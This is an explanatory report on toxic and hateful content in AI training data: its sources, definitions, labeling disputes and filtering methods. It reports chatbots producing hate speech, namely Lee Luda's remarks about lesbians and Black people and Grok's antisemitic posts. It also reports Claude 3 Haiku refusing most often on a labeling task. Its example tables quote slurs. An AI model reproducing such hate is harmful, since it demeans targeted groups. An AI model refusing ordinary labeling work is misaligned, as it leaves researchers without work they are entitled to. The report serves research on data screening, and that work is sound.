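# Toxic and hateful content in AI training data: what counts, how it is removed and how removal is documented

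## Training data and why developers screen it for toxic text

An AI model learns from training data, which is mostly text for a language model and captioned pictures for an image generator. Developers take much of this data from the web, where some of what people post is hateful, abusive or aggressive. Such material is called toxic content. It includes hate speech, which attacks or demeans people because of a group characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability, though people disagree about exactly what counts. Most large developers screen their data by searching it for items that may be toxic, and they usually remove some of what they find before training starts.

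### Where the data comes from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns from an enormous body of general text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Nobody marks which passages are good, so training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make it better at predicting both encyclopedia entries and racist forum posts. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user types in.

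Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) described it as a series of uncurated, multilingual monthly snapshots, each containing 200 to 300 terabytes of text. The snapshot from late 2020 held 2.6 billion pages. These figures are old, but they show the scale of the problem. The researchers had enough hardware to examine only 1% of the files, which still left them with 5.8 million pages. Developers seldom train on the raw snapshots. They start from cleaned versions such as Google's C4 or Hugging Face's FineWeb, whose makers have already removed duplicates and junk and applied their own filters. Developers who use these datasets therefore inherit their makers' screening decisions.

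Books, Wikipedia, academic papers and forums supply much of the rest. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes the training data for the early OpenAI models. GPT-1 was trained on English books, GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and GPT-3 on a mix of Common Crawl, an expanded version of the Reddit-linked pages, books and Wikipedia. A forum can therefore shape a training set even if none of its posts are included. For example, the builders of an open copy of GPT-2's data kept a page only if the Reddit post linking to it had a popularity score of at least 3, so Reddit users' votes helped determine which pages were included.

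Image generators learn from image-caption pairs. LAION-5B contains more than five billion such pairs, also drawn from Common Crawl. Each consists of an image's web address and the short description in the page's code. Screening these pairs is harder than screening text alone, because an ordinary photograph and an ordinary phrase can be demeaning together.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how a model behaves. It uses far less data than earlier training, and the developer writes, buys or selects that data. It can include sample conversations or ratings of the model's answers. The ratings serve as rewards for the kind of output the developer wants. Developers can include toxic text on purpose, such as an abusive request paired with a suitable refusal. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. It is not training data, so changes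 to it take effect at once, without retraining.

### What base models do with it

The most obvious worry is imitation, since a model that can predict racist posts can also write them. Gehman and colleagues built the best-known early test for toxic output. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had language models continue each first half 25 times, with up to 20 tokens per attempt. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a text is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment", and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

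GPT-1 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 60% of harmless prompts, meaning prompts that themselves scored below the toxicity threshold. The figure was 50% for GPT-3 and 48% for GPT-2. The lowest was 44%, from a model called CTRL in a setting that steers it towards Wikipedia's style. For toxic prompts, the figures ranged from 82% to 90%.

If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a toxic output about once in 40 attempts would be enough to produce the 48%, so the figure does not mean that half of what GPT-2 wrote was toxic. The real average must be somewhat higher, because the risk is uneven and some prompts produce toxic text repeatedly. Even once in 40 is a lot for a product with many users. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later language model from Google, calls even 1 toxic suggestion in 100 very problematic for applications. Perspective, the scoring tool, also makes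 mistakes. When Gehman and colleagues read 100 of GPT-2's outputs, they agreed with its ratings on 80%.

Gehman and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence that pretraining data matters a good deal to how toxic a model's output is. When they gave GPT-2 extra training on web documents that Perspective had scored as non-toxic, its rate of toxic output on harmless prompts fell from 48% to a still substantial 23%. Extra training on toxic documents raised the rate to 77%. Blocking every word on a list of slurs and swearwords, with no new training, lowered it only to 43%.

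With no prompt, CTRL's Wikipedia setting was clearly less toxic than the other models, but on real prompts it was nearly as toxic. Gehman and colleagues took this to mean that even a model trained only on Wikipedia can produce toxic text in some contexts. That seems too strong, since CTRL had also learned from other web text and the setting only steers it. Luccioni and Viviano raise the related possibility that a model might combine several inoffensive sentences into an offensive one, which no filter could rule out.

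These are all base models from 2018 to 2020. Most people now use models only after post-training, and often with further safeguards added, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots.

### What a hateful output reveals: Lee Luda and Grok

When a chatbot says something hateful in public, people tend to conclude that its training data is full of hateful text. Two incidents show how far that inference holds.

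In December 2020 the Seoul startup Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda), a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It drew more than 750,000 users in 20 days before the company suspended it, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021). Bu's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)* quotes replies including "disgusting" and "creepy" in answer to a question about lesbians, and a remark that Black people "look creepy".

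The training data came from private conversations on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service. People had submitted them to Scatter Lab's apps, which analyzed how much affection the messages showed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that the country's privacy regulator found the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users for training. The company also built a database of 100 million messages from women in their twenties, from which the chatbot selected its replies.

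A Luda reply, then, was a sentence that a real person had once typed to someone else. Few incidents tie an output to its data so closely, but the tie is to the reply database and does not show how common hateful messages were among the 9.4 billion. The original message also need not have been hateful. Someone who typed "disgusting" may have been describing food, and the word became an insult to lesbians only when the program used it to answer a question about them. A screen that checked messages one at a time would have passed it. Scatter Lab blocked certain keywords from the start, according to a Korea Herald report in the AI Incident Database, but its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, conceded that keywords could not stop every inappropriate conversation.

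Media reports on the chatbot's offensive language prompted the investigation, but the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about US$92,900) for eight breaches of privacy law. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that the company decided to discard both the reply database and the trained model. It would keep the chats that the apps had collected unless a user asked for deletion.

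Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, composes its replies instead of picking them from a stock, which makes it much harder to trace offensive output to its source. On 8 July 2025 it posted praise of Hitler on the social network X, made insinuations about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, given at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of 7 July had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible and named three. They told Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever hate speech was already in the thread. The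 company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

If xAI's account is right, the same model behaved differently on Monday and Tuesday, so its training data cannot explain the change. That account explains the trigger, but not the source of the antisemitic tropes. The three lines contain none, so Grok must have drawn them from the posts it was given or from its training. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, argued that they came from training. For a model to talk about conspiracy theories, he told Morrow and Eadicicco in *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*, "it had to have been trained on conspiracy theories". This is plausible but doesn't establish much, since nearly any web-scale collection will contain some. Jesse Glass,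 a researcher at Decide AI, made the stronger claim that Grok appeared to have been trained "disproportionately" on such text. Neither man had direct knowledge of xAI's methods, and a day of bad posts is not enough evidence for a claim about proportions.

In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing of New York University also said that a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He was speaking before xAI published its account, and about a different instruction, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. His remark that "we don't know what the pre-training data is" has held up better.

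On 12 July, the day of the apology, Musk undercut his own company's explanation. He wrote that hours of work on Grok's instructions had not fixed the problem and blamed "too much garbage" in the underlying model, in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). His complaint was broader than hate speech. In the same post he complained just as much about left-wing answers, and Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) shows that in June, while annoyed at Grok's answers, he used "garbage" for uncorrected data in general.

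A few days later, web search turned out to be another route. Grok 4, the newer version, had called itself "MechaHitler" after a search returned the meme, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded xAI's fixes on his blog. A hateful phrase can thus reach a user without having been in the training data.

### How a filter makes mistakes: a worked example

Measuring the toxic text in a training set requires access to the set and a way to sort it. A filter is a rule or program that selects which items to remove. The simplest filters use a blocklist, a list of words or web addresses that trigger removal. Others use a classifier, a trained program that scores how likely each item is to be toxic. The developer then picks a threshold, and every item that scores above it counts as toxic. Gehman and colleagues used the classifier Perspective with a threshold of 0.5.

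Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 documents and 2% of them are toxic, close to the share Gehman and colleagues measured in one set of web pages. A filter catches 90% of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| All documents | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

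Recall is the share of toxic documents that the filter catches, here 18,000 of 20,000, or 90%. The 9,800 harmless documents it removes are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly toxic, here 18,000 of 27,800, or about 65%. The residual rate is the share of remaining documents that are toxic, here 2,000 of 972,200, or about 0.2%.

More than a third of the filter's removals are wrong, even though it misjudges only about 1% of harmless documents, because harmless documents outnumber toxic ones 49 to 1. Precision therefore depends on the collection as well as the filter. The same filter's precision would drop to about 15% on a set where only 0.2% of documents are toxic, and rise to 99% on a test set that is half toxic. Readers need to know how much toxic text a set contained to interpret a precision figure measured on it.

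Lowering the filter's threshold catches more toxic documents but also removes more harmless ones. If recall rises to 95% and the filter flags 3% of harmless documents, the residual rate halves to about 0.1%, but the number of harmless documents lost triples to 29,400. On a web snapshot of 2.6 billion pages, the original settings would leave 5.2 million toxic pages in place and remove about 25 million harmless ones.

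Running the filter gives a developer only one of these numbers, the 27,800 removals. To estimate the others, people have to read and label samples of both the removed and the kept documents. Labeling the kept documents is tedious because only about one in 486 is toxic, so a reader who checks 1,000 should expect to find two.

### Where developers report it

Outsiders learn of such figures, if at all, from documentation that developers publish. A datasheet explains why a dataset's makers built it, what it contains, and how they collected and cleaned it. A model card briefly describes a trained model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card covers the product built around a model, including its safety tests and safeguards such as output filters. A public summary is the overview of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models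 to publish.

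## What counts as hateful, abusive or aggressive content, and who decides

The worked example in the previous section assumed that 2% of the documents were toxic. A real figure depends on the definition of "toxic" and on who used it to label the classifier's training examples. Developers who use an existing tool accept its makers' choice of both.

### Four working definitions

Perspective API, which produced Gehman and colleagues' figures, has been the most influential tool. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, counts a rude comment as toxic only if it is also "likely to make someone leave a discussion", according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. The tool also gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit language and identity attacks.

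Toxicity in this sense is mostly about manners, and a comment can be toxic without mentioning any group. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) concluded that toxicity cannot be equated with hate speech in any substantive or legal sense. The identity-attack score may not separate hate speech from toxicity very well, although its name sounds closer to hate speech. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) applied Perspective to German tweets and found that five of the scores, including toxicity and identity attack, largely rose and fell together, with a median correlation of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1.

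IBM filters for hate, abuse and profanity, or HAP. In *Purifying AI*, Jonker and Gomstyn define hate speech as hatred of a person or group because of an attribute such as race, religion, disability or gender, with an intent to hurt, humiliate or promote violence. Abusive language is rude or hurtful language meant to bully or demean. Profanity covers expletives, insults and sexually explicit words, whatever the speaker's intent. The classifier scores how likely each sentence is to contain any of these, and the user sets the threshold. HAP is a very broad category, since a sentence can qualify for a swearword alone.

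Pérez, Giudici and Luque (2021) released *pysentimiento*, a free toolkit for analyzing social media text, and researchers have since used its hate-speech model to audit image captions. The model was trained on English and Spanish tweets prepared for a 2019 competition. According to *UTFPR at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (2019), each tweet had three yes-or-no labels for whether it was hateful, whether the hate was aimed at an individual or a group, and whether the author was aggressive. The tweets covered a narrow range of subjects. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, describe the model as detecting misogyny and racism, and *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that captions of pictures of women scored higher on all three measures, which fits the model's focus on hate against women.

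The "targeted" score is easy to misread. Birhane and colleagues cite a caption claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed American jobs. It scored 0.90 for hateful but only 0.02 for targeted, presumably because it concerns a group and the label picks out attacks on individuals. Another caption, "slave punished by angry blond mistress", scored at least 0.89 on all three labels, although it could describe a fetish photograph or a painting and doesn't clearly attack any group.

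Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) drew the distinction between hateful and merely offensive language in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or is meant to be derogatory or to humiliate or insult its members. They classed other rude language as "offensive" and everything else as "neither". The three classes were meant to stop researchers from labelling people as hate speakers for quoting rap lyrics or swearing at friends.

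The terms for toxic and hateful content have never been fully settled. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) notes that researchers use both "offensive" and "abusive" as umbrella terms, but that "abusive" implies intent. A personal attack targets an individual and need not involve identity, while cyberbullying is repeated over time. Illegal hate speech is another category, and its limits vary by country.

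### Five sentences under four definitions

The differences are easiest to see when one slur is used in several ways. People use "bitch", for example, both to demean women and as a term of affection. The table applies the written definitions to five sentences, and its entries are readings of those definitions, not outputs of the tools.

| Sentence | Perspective | IBM HAP | pysentimiento | Davidson and colleagues |
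|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shut up, you stupid bitch", to a woman in an argument | Toxic | Abuse and profanity, arguably hate | Hateful, aimed at an individual, aggressive | Hate or offensive |
| "Happy birthday, bitch, love you!", between female friends | Not toxic | Profanity | Not hateful | Offensive or neither |
| "The mayor said a protester had called her a 'stupid bitch'", in a news report | Not toxic | Profanity | Not hateful | Neither |
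| "Somebody show the new boss where the kitchen is", about a woman | Toxic | Hate or abuse | Hateful, aimed at an individual | Hate |
| "You guys are a bunch of losers" | Toxic | Abuse | Not hateful | Offensive |

A filter that followed IBM's definitions exactly would remove all five sentences. One that followed Perspective's would keep the birthday message and the news report. A filter that removed only what Davidson and colleagues call hate would remove the kitchen joke, which contains no rude word, but might keep the first sentence, because their human coders tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist ones as only offensive. Nothing in the written definition supports that distinction.

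Real classifiers depart from these verdicts, mostly because they process the words without the situation. The birthday message is harmless because of who is speaking to whom, which a line of scraped text seldom reveals. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed how Perspective then scored African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. A greeting with a reclaimed slur scored 90% for toxicity, against 7% for "What's up, bro!". "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of these dialects understand as harmless, scored 95%, and "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%.

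Filters can also mistake news reports for hateful content. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built to separate text that discusses a harm ("topical") from text that promotes it ("toxic"). Even so, most of the pages it wrongly flagged were reports of hateful or violent incidents. Its precision on hate and violence was only 0.59, measured against labels produced by another AI model.

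The likely error with the kitchen joke is that a classifier misses it. Davidson and colleagues' classifier put some openly hateful tweets in the "neither" class because they contained no slur. One of these tweets called people outside the white Protestant majority "foreign filth". The researchers had collected only tweets containing terms from a list of supposed hate words, so their data would have left out much coded hate.

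Better language models should help with this, but researchers have tested it less widely than one might expect. Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate-speech detection from 2017 to 2025. According to Vergani's summary in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026), only 30.4% of the studies fully addressed implicit hate and 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report such an analysis. These percentages describe what researchers examined, not how often current classifiers fail.

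The "losers" sentence resembles a real comment in Civil Comments, a public dataset of labeled comments hosted by Hugging Face. That comment, "haha you guys are a bunch of losers", has a toxicity value of 0.894 and an identity-attack value of 0.021. These values are consistent with 42 of 47 raters calling it toxic and one seeing an attack on a group.

### How Perspective turns ratings into a score

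According to *Collective moderation*, between 3 and 10 paid raters decide whether each comment in Perspective's training data is toxic. The share who say yes becomes the comment's label, so 6 out of 10 gives 0.6. The model then learns to predict these labels from the text alone. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) used 38 million labeled records, most of them English, for the version described in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. That version's main output is a toxicity probability between 0 and 1.

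*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Perspective score of 0.6 on a new text does not mean that 60% of people would call it toxic. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any ordinary collection, and nobody has linked the scores to severity or to agreement among readers. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that when Perspective rated a comment 90% likely to be toxic, only about half the participants agreed.

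The raters also used a broader standard than Jigsaw's public definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if either condition applied. Raters could therefore label a rude joke as toxic in the training data even if nobody would leave over it.

Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. This casts doubt on the idea that toxic comments drive people away, and it suggests that whether people leave a discussion is a poor measure of how toxic the comments are.

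Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation did not mention, so a developer who submitted whole web pages would have screened little more than their opening paragraphs. Its scores also varied between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### What happens when Perspective closes

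Jigsaw is closing the service. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter pretraining data and another 61 used it to evaluate language models. Some developers have used it for both, which can hide its errors. If it misses coded hate in the training data, it will also miss coded hate in the model's output, and the model will look clean.

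Repeating older work was already difficult, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a way to call an earlier version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored Gehman and colleagues' prompts in February 2023. The number above the toxicity threshold had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, which they report as a 49% drop, although these totals give 46%. Some of the change was plainly an improvement. For example, the toxicity score of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, had fallen from 0.87 to 0.01.

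The shift also affected comparisons between models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored saved outputs from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, which altered 24 places in the ranking, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. Rescoring the outputs of GPT-2 and its contemporaries also lowered their toxicity rates, so the percentages in the previous section depend on the 2020 version of Perspective as much as on the models.

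From January 2027, nobody will be able to run even this kind of check. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. But scoring a new training set or a new model's output would require the Perspective models themselves, which Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release.

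The obvious replacements also have problems. Detoxify, a popular open-source classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures. A developer can at least get a fixed version to cite by downloading an open model and keeping a copy.

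### How far labelers agree, and what sways them

Davidson and colleagues had at least three people label each of about 25,000 tweets, using a written definition and a paragraph explaining it. The crowdsourcing company reported 92% agreement, but most of the tweets were obviously offensive, and coders agreed less often about hate speech. A majority of coders chose "hate speech" for 5% of the tweets, and all of them did for only 1.3%. At least one coder therefore disagreed on roughly three in four of the tweets labeled as hate speech, compared with about three in ten of those labeled as offensive.

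In 2019, Sap and colleagues tested whether a little context would change the labels people gave tweets. They collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets, some from Davidson and colleagues' data, under three conditions. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another was also told which dialect a program had detected in it, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. With no context, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. This fell to 33.1% with the dialect note and 30.1% with the prompt about race.

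The text was identical in all three conditions, so the drop must come from the instructions. The lower figure may not be the right one, however. About 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, raters normally see no such context, so a classifier trained on their labels will tend to flag more text in the dialect.

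Agreement in this experiment was moderate. When asked whether a tweet was offensive to anyone, two workers gave the same answer 76% of the time. Some of those matches would happen even if people answered at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.30 when workers said whether a tweet offended them personally.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined how raters' beliefs were related to their judgments. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and filled in questionnaires about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and those who thought hate speech does harm found them more offensive (0.45). Ratings of the anti-Black posts differed only slightly by race, averaging 3.85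 out of 5 among Black participants and 3.59 among white participants.

In a second study, closer to ordinary labeling work, 173 people rated 571 posts. The links between beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts were in the same direction as in the first study, but weaker. Conservative raters were more likely to see posts in African American English as racist, especially those containing a reclaimed slur. The raters' race had no detectable effect on how they rated posts in the dialect.

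The researchers also compared Perspective's scores with these ratings. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated slightly better with the ratings of people high on the racist-beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of people low on it (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot. There is stronger evidence for the broader point that raters' identity affects labels. *Designing Toxic Content Classification* found disagreement on 85% of comments, and linked ratings to people's own experience of harassment and to whether they belonged to a group that is often targeted. Perspective API's research page lists a study by its own team that also found a significant effect of identity.

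### One fixed definition or a record of disagreement

Part of this disagreement arises because people were answering different questions. *Annotators with Attitudes* deliberately asked for personal opinions and supplied no definition. *Detecting Abusive Albanian* (2021) argues instead that a concise definition makes labeling easier and more reliable. Mendu and colleagues' experience seems to support this. Two in-house experts labeled 491 web pages under detailed guidelines, and their agreement reached 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The pages and categories differ too much from Sap and colleagues' tweets for a direct comparison, and two colleagues who have discussed the guidelines may also miss the same things.

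A fixed definition also has a practical advantage. A filter has to keep or remove each document, and outsiders can check those decisions only against a stated rule. If each labeler applies a private standard, nobody can tell whether a disputed removal was a mistake.

Sap and colleagues object that averaging labels into a single verdict hides whose view prevailed. In their second study, two Black raters, two white liberals and two white conservatives rated each post. If a post targeted Black people and only the two Black raters found it toxic, a majority vote would label it harmless. Perspective's fractional labels would show that two of the six raters found it toxic, but not who those two were.

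Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to keep that information and to base scores on how much people agree. But publishing details about raters puts their privacy at risk, and covering several groups takes more raters per item. Some disagreement is also simply error, which doesn't need to be preserved as a minority viewpoint. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet about curiosity being "a b*tch" among those labeled as hate, and suspected that coders had skimmed it and taken curiosity for a person.

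The two approaches can be combined if a developer gives raters one definition, keeps each person's answer, and chooses the threshold afterwards. Jigsaw has done something like this with its public data. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes a release of individual labels from almost 9,000 raters. With one definition, all raters answer the same question, and their individual answers show how much they disagree about each item. Someone still has to decide how many objections are enough to remove a document, but that choice is then visible.

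### The people who do the labeling

All of this requires people to read the material. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing firm Sama, to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI wanted the labels for a classifier that could detect such text in ChatGPT's output and help remove it from training data. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Several said they were expected to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which Sama disputed. The four Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama had ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early.

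Pozzobon and colleagues likewise describe lasting psychological harm as a serious risk for people who rate highly toxic text. In July 2023 former workers on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions, and in early 2025 Kenyan data workers formed the Data Labelers Association to press for better pay and mental health support.

Language models have also taken over some of the reading. Mendu and colleagues needed people to label only their 491 test pages. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 3 million web pages according to written instructions, then trained their filter on a selection of the results. Checked against the experts' labels, the model's "toxic" labels had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. This spares people much unpleasant reading, but it gives more power to whoever writes the instructions, because the model applies one prompt to every page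 without the disagreement over definitions that a crowd of raters can provide. Hartmann and colleagues warn that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

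## How developers screen and remove toxic content

Developers usually screen pretraining data in stages, with the fastest first so that slower ones have less text to process. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model small enough for phones, gives this reason for the order of its steps. When the filters are simple rules, their order affects only the processing time. The rule-based filters in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, would keep the same pages in any order, so it makes sense to run the slow language check last.

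An invented example helps to compare the methods. A web page of 40 sentences contains a local newspaper's report on plans for a mosque, followed by readers' comments. One comment contains a swearword, and three other sentences demean Muslims without any rude words.

### Web addresses

The filters that need the least computation check only a page's web address. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, built an English dataset of five trillion tokens using only this kind of filter for harmful content. They dropped every page from about 4.6 million domains on a list that a French university maintains for blocking websites on campus networks. They also searched each address for words from three lists. Unmistakable terms such as "groupsex" counted anywhere in the address, even inside a longer word. Terms such as "porn" counted only as whole words, and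 milder ones such as "webcam" counted only if two appeared in the same address. The two-match rule avoids removing many medical and legal pages, and keeping "ass" off the match-anywhere list avoids removing pages with "Massachusetts" in their address.

Blocking listed domains catches a lot of pornography and very little hate. The list had 4.5 million adult domains but only 390 entries in its category for hate and racism, fewer than one in 10,000. The mosque page would pass, as would nearly any hateful comment on a newspaper site or a large forum. Penedo and colleagues deliberately chose this approach because they worried that classifiers remove too much text by and about minorities, and that word lists remove legal and medical pages.

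Address filters are still the usual first step, partly because they take little processing time. *Olmo 3* started from 252.6 billion documents, and its address filters, which use word lists from RefinedWeb and FineWeb, removed 0.9% of them and took 1.68% of the processing time. *From Data to Device* uses the same French list of domains. *FLUX* (2026) combines a domain blocklist with three levels of address words, much like RefinedWeb's. On part of a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, the three word lists together removed less than 0.1% of the data.

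### Word lists

The next least demanding method is to search the text itself for forbidden words. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the C4 dataset, describes deleting every page that contained any word on a published list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". This needs no trained model, only the page's text and a search program.

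*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces the list to a search engine, whose developers wanted to keep such words out of autocomplete suggestions. A false positive in autocomplete removes one suggestion, but in C4 it removes a whole page. Because the list includes "sex" as well as slurs, the filter removed some medical and legal pages. It would also remove the mosque page, but only because of the swearword, without which the three sentences about Muslims would have stayed in.

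Some developers use more forgiving rules, which don't remove a long document for a single offensive word. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes how IBM screened computer code, where offensive words are often in programmers' comments. IBM counted the words from its list of hateful, abusive and profane terms in each file, and removed files whose count exceeded a threshold. The developers of ROOTS, a multilingual dataset, instead removed texts with a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024).

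Other developers still remove every document that contains a listed word. *Fietje* (2024), on a Dutch language model, did so even for "zak", which often just means "bag". The project was further training an existing model on only high-quality text, so it could discard more documents than a project training a model from scratch.

### Fast classifiers

A classifier learns from labeled examples, so it can detect insults that no word list contains. Classifiers built with fastText, an open-source tool, are among those that need the least computing power, and they run on ordinary processors. FastText turns words into lists of numbers, averages them and computes a score from the average. This method largely ignores word order, so it is poor at telling an insult from a report of one.

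*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-trillion-token English dataset screened with two fastText classifiers, one for "hate" and one for "NSFW" (not safe for work). Both were trained on a public Jigsaw dataset of online comments. Despite its name, the "hate" classifier looks for toxicity in general, because its positive examples include comments that Jigsaw's raters had marked as threats, insults or simply toxic. The "NSFW" classifier was trained on obscene comments and is meant to find toxic text on sexual or obscene topics, not all sexual content.

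Both classifiers score each sentence separately. If a sentence scores above the threshold on either one, the pipeline deletes it and keeps the rest of the page. The pipeline would probably delete the swearing comment on the mosque page. It is harder to predict whether it would delete the three demeaning sentences, since they contain none of the words that mark most of the training examples.

Soldaini and colleagues measured 122 processor-hours per terabyte when they ran C4's cleaning recipe on their software. At that rate, one large cloud machine would need about five days to process the 200 terabytes of raw files behind Dolma. The toxicity classifiers would add to this time but need no special hardware.

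### Transformer classifiers

Transformers, the type of neural network used in current language models, process each word in relation to the words around it. A transformer classifier is therefore more likely to distinguish "you people are animals" from "you people love animals", but it needs far more computation.

IBM's HAP filter is a transformer that scores sentences. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024) describes how to use those scores to filter documents. The developer sets a score threshold for sentences and a maximum share of sentences that may exceed it, then discards any document over that share. This method can keep a long article that contains an isolated insult, but because the filter scores each sentence separately, it gives a quoted slur the same score whether the next sentence condemns or applauds it.

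IBM built a smaller version of its model for speed. According to Jonker and Gomstyn, the smaller model has 38 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and runs eight times faster than its 125-million-parameter predecessor on an ordinary processor, and twice as fast on a graphics chip.

### Toxicity of the Commons and its second life in Apertus

Every classifier depends on labeled examples, and most public examples are recent online comments in English. Arnett and colleagues needed different examples because they were screening Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain texts in several languages, mostly scanned books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. An existing classifier they tried did badly. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, and it reacted to words such as "fear" and "army".

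Arnett and colleagues made new labels, mostly by machine. Human annotators scored only 15 passages, which the researchers used to compare language models and refine the instructions. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and tended to score too high, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Llama 3.1's scores were closest to the annotators', so the researchers used it to label all two million passages, which were in nine languages, including Latin. Fifteen passages is a weak basis for trusting two million labels, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not afford to have people verify them.

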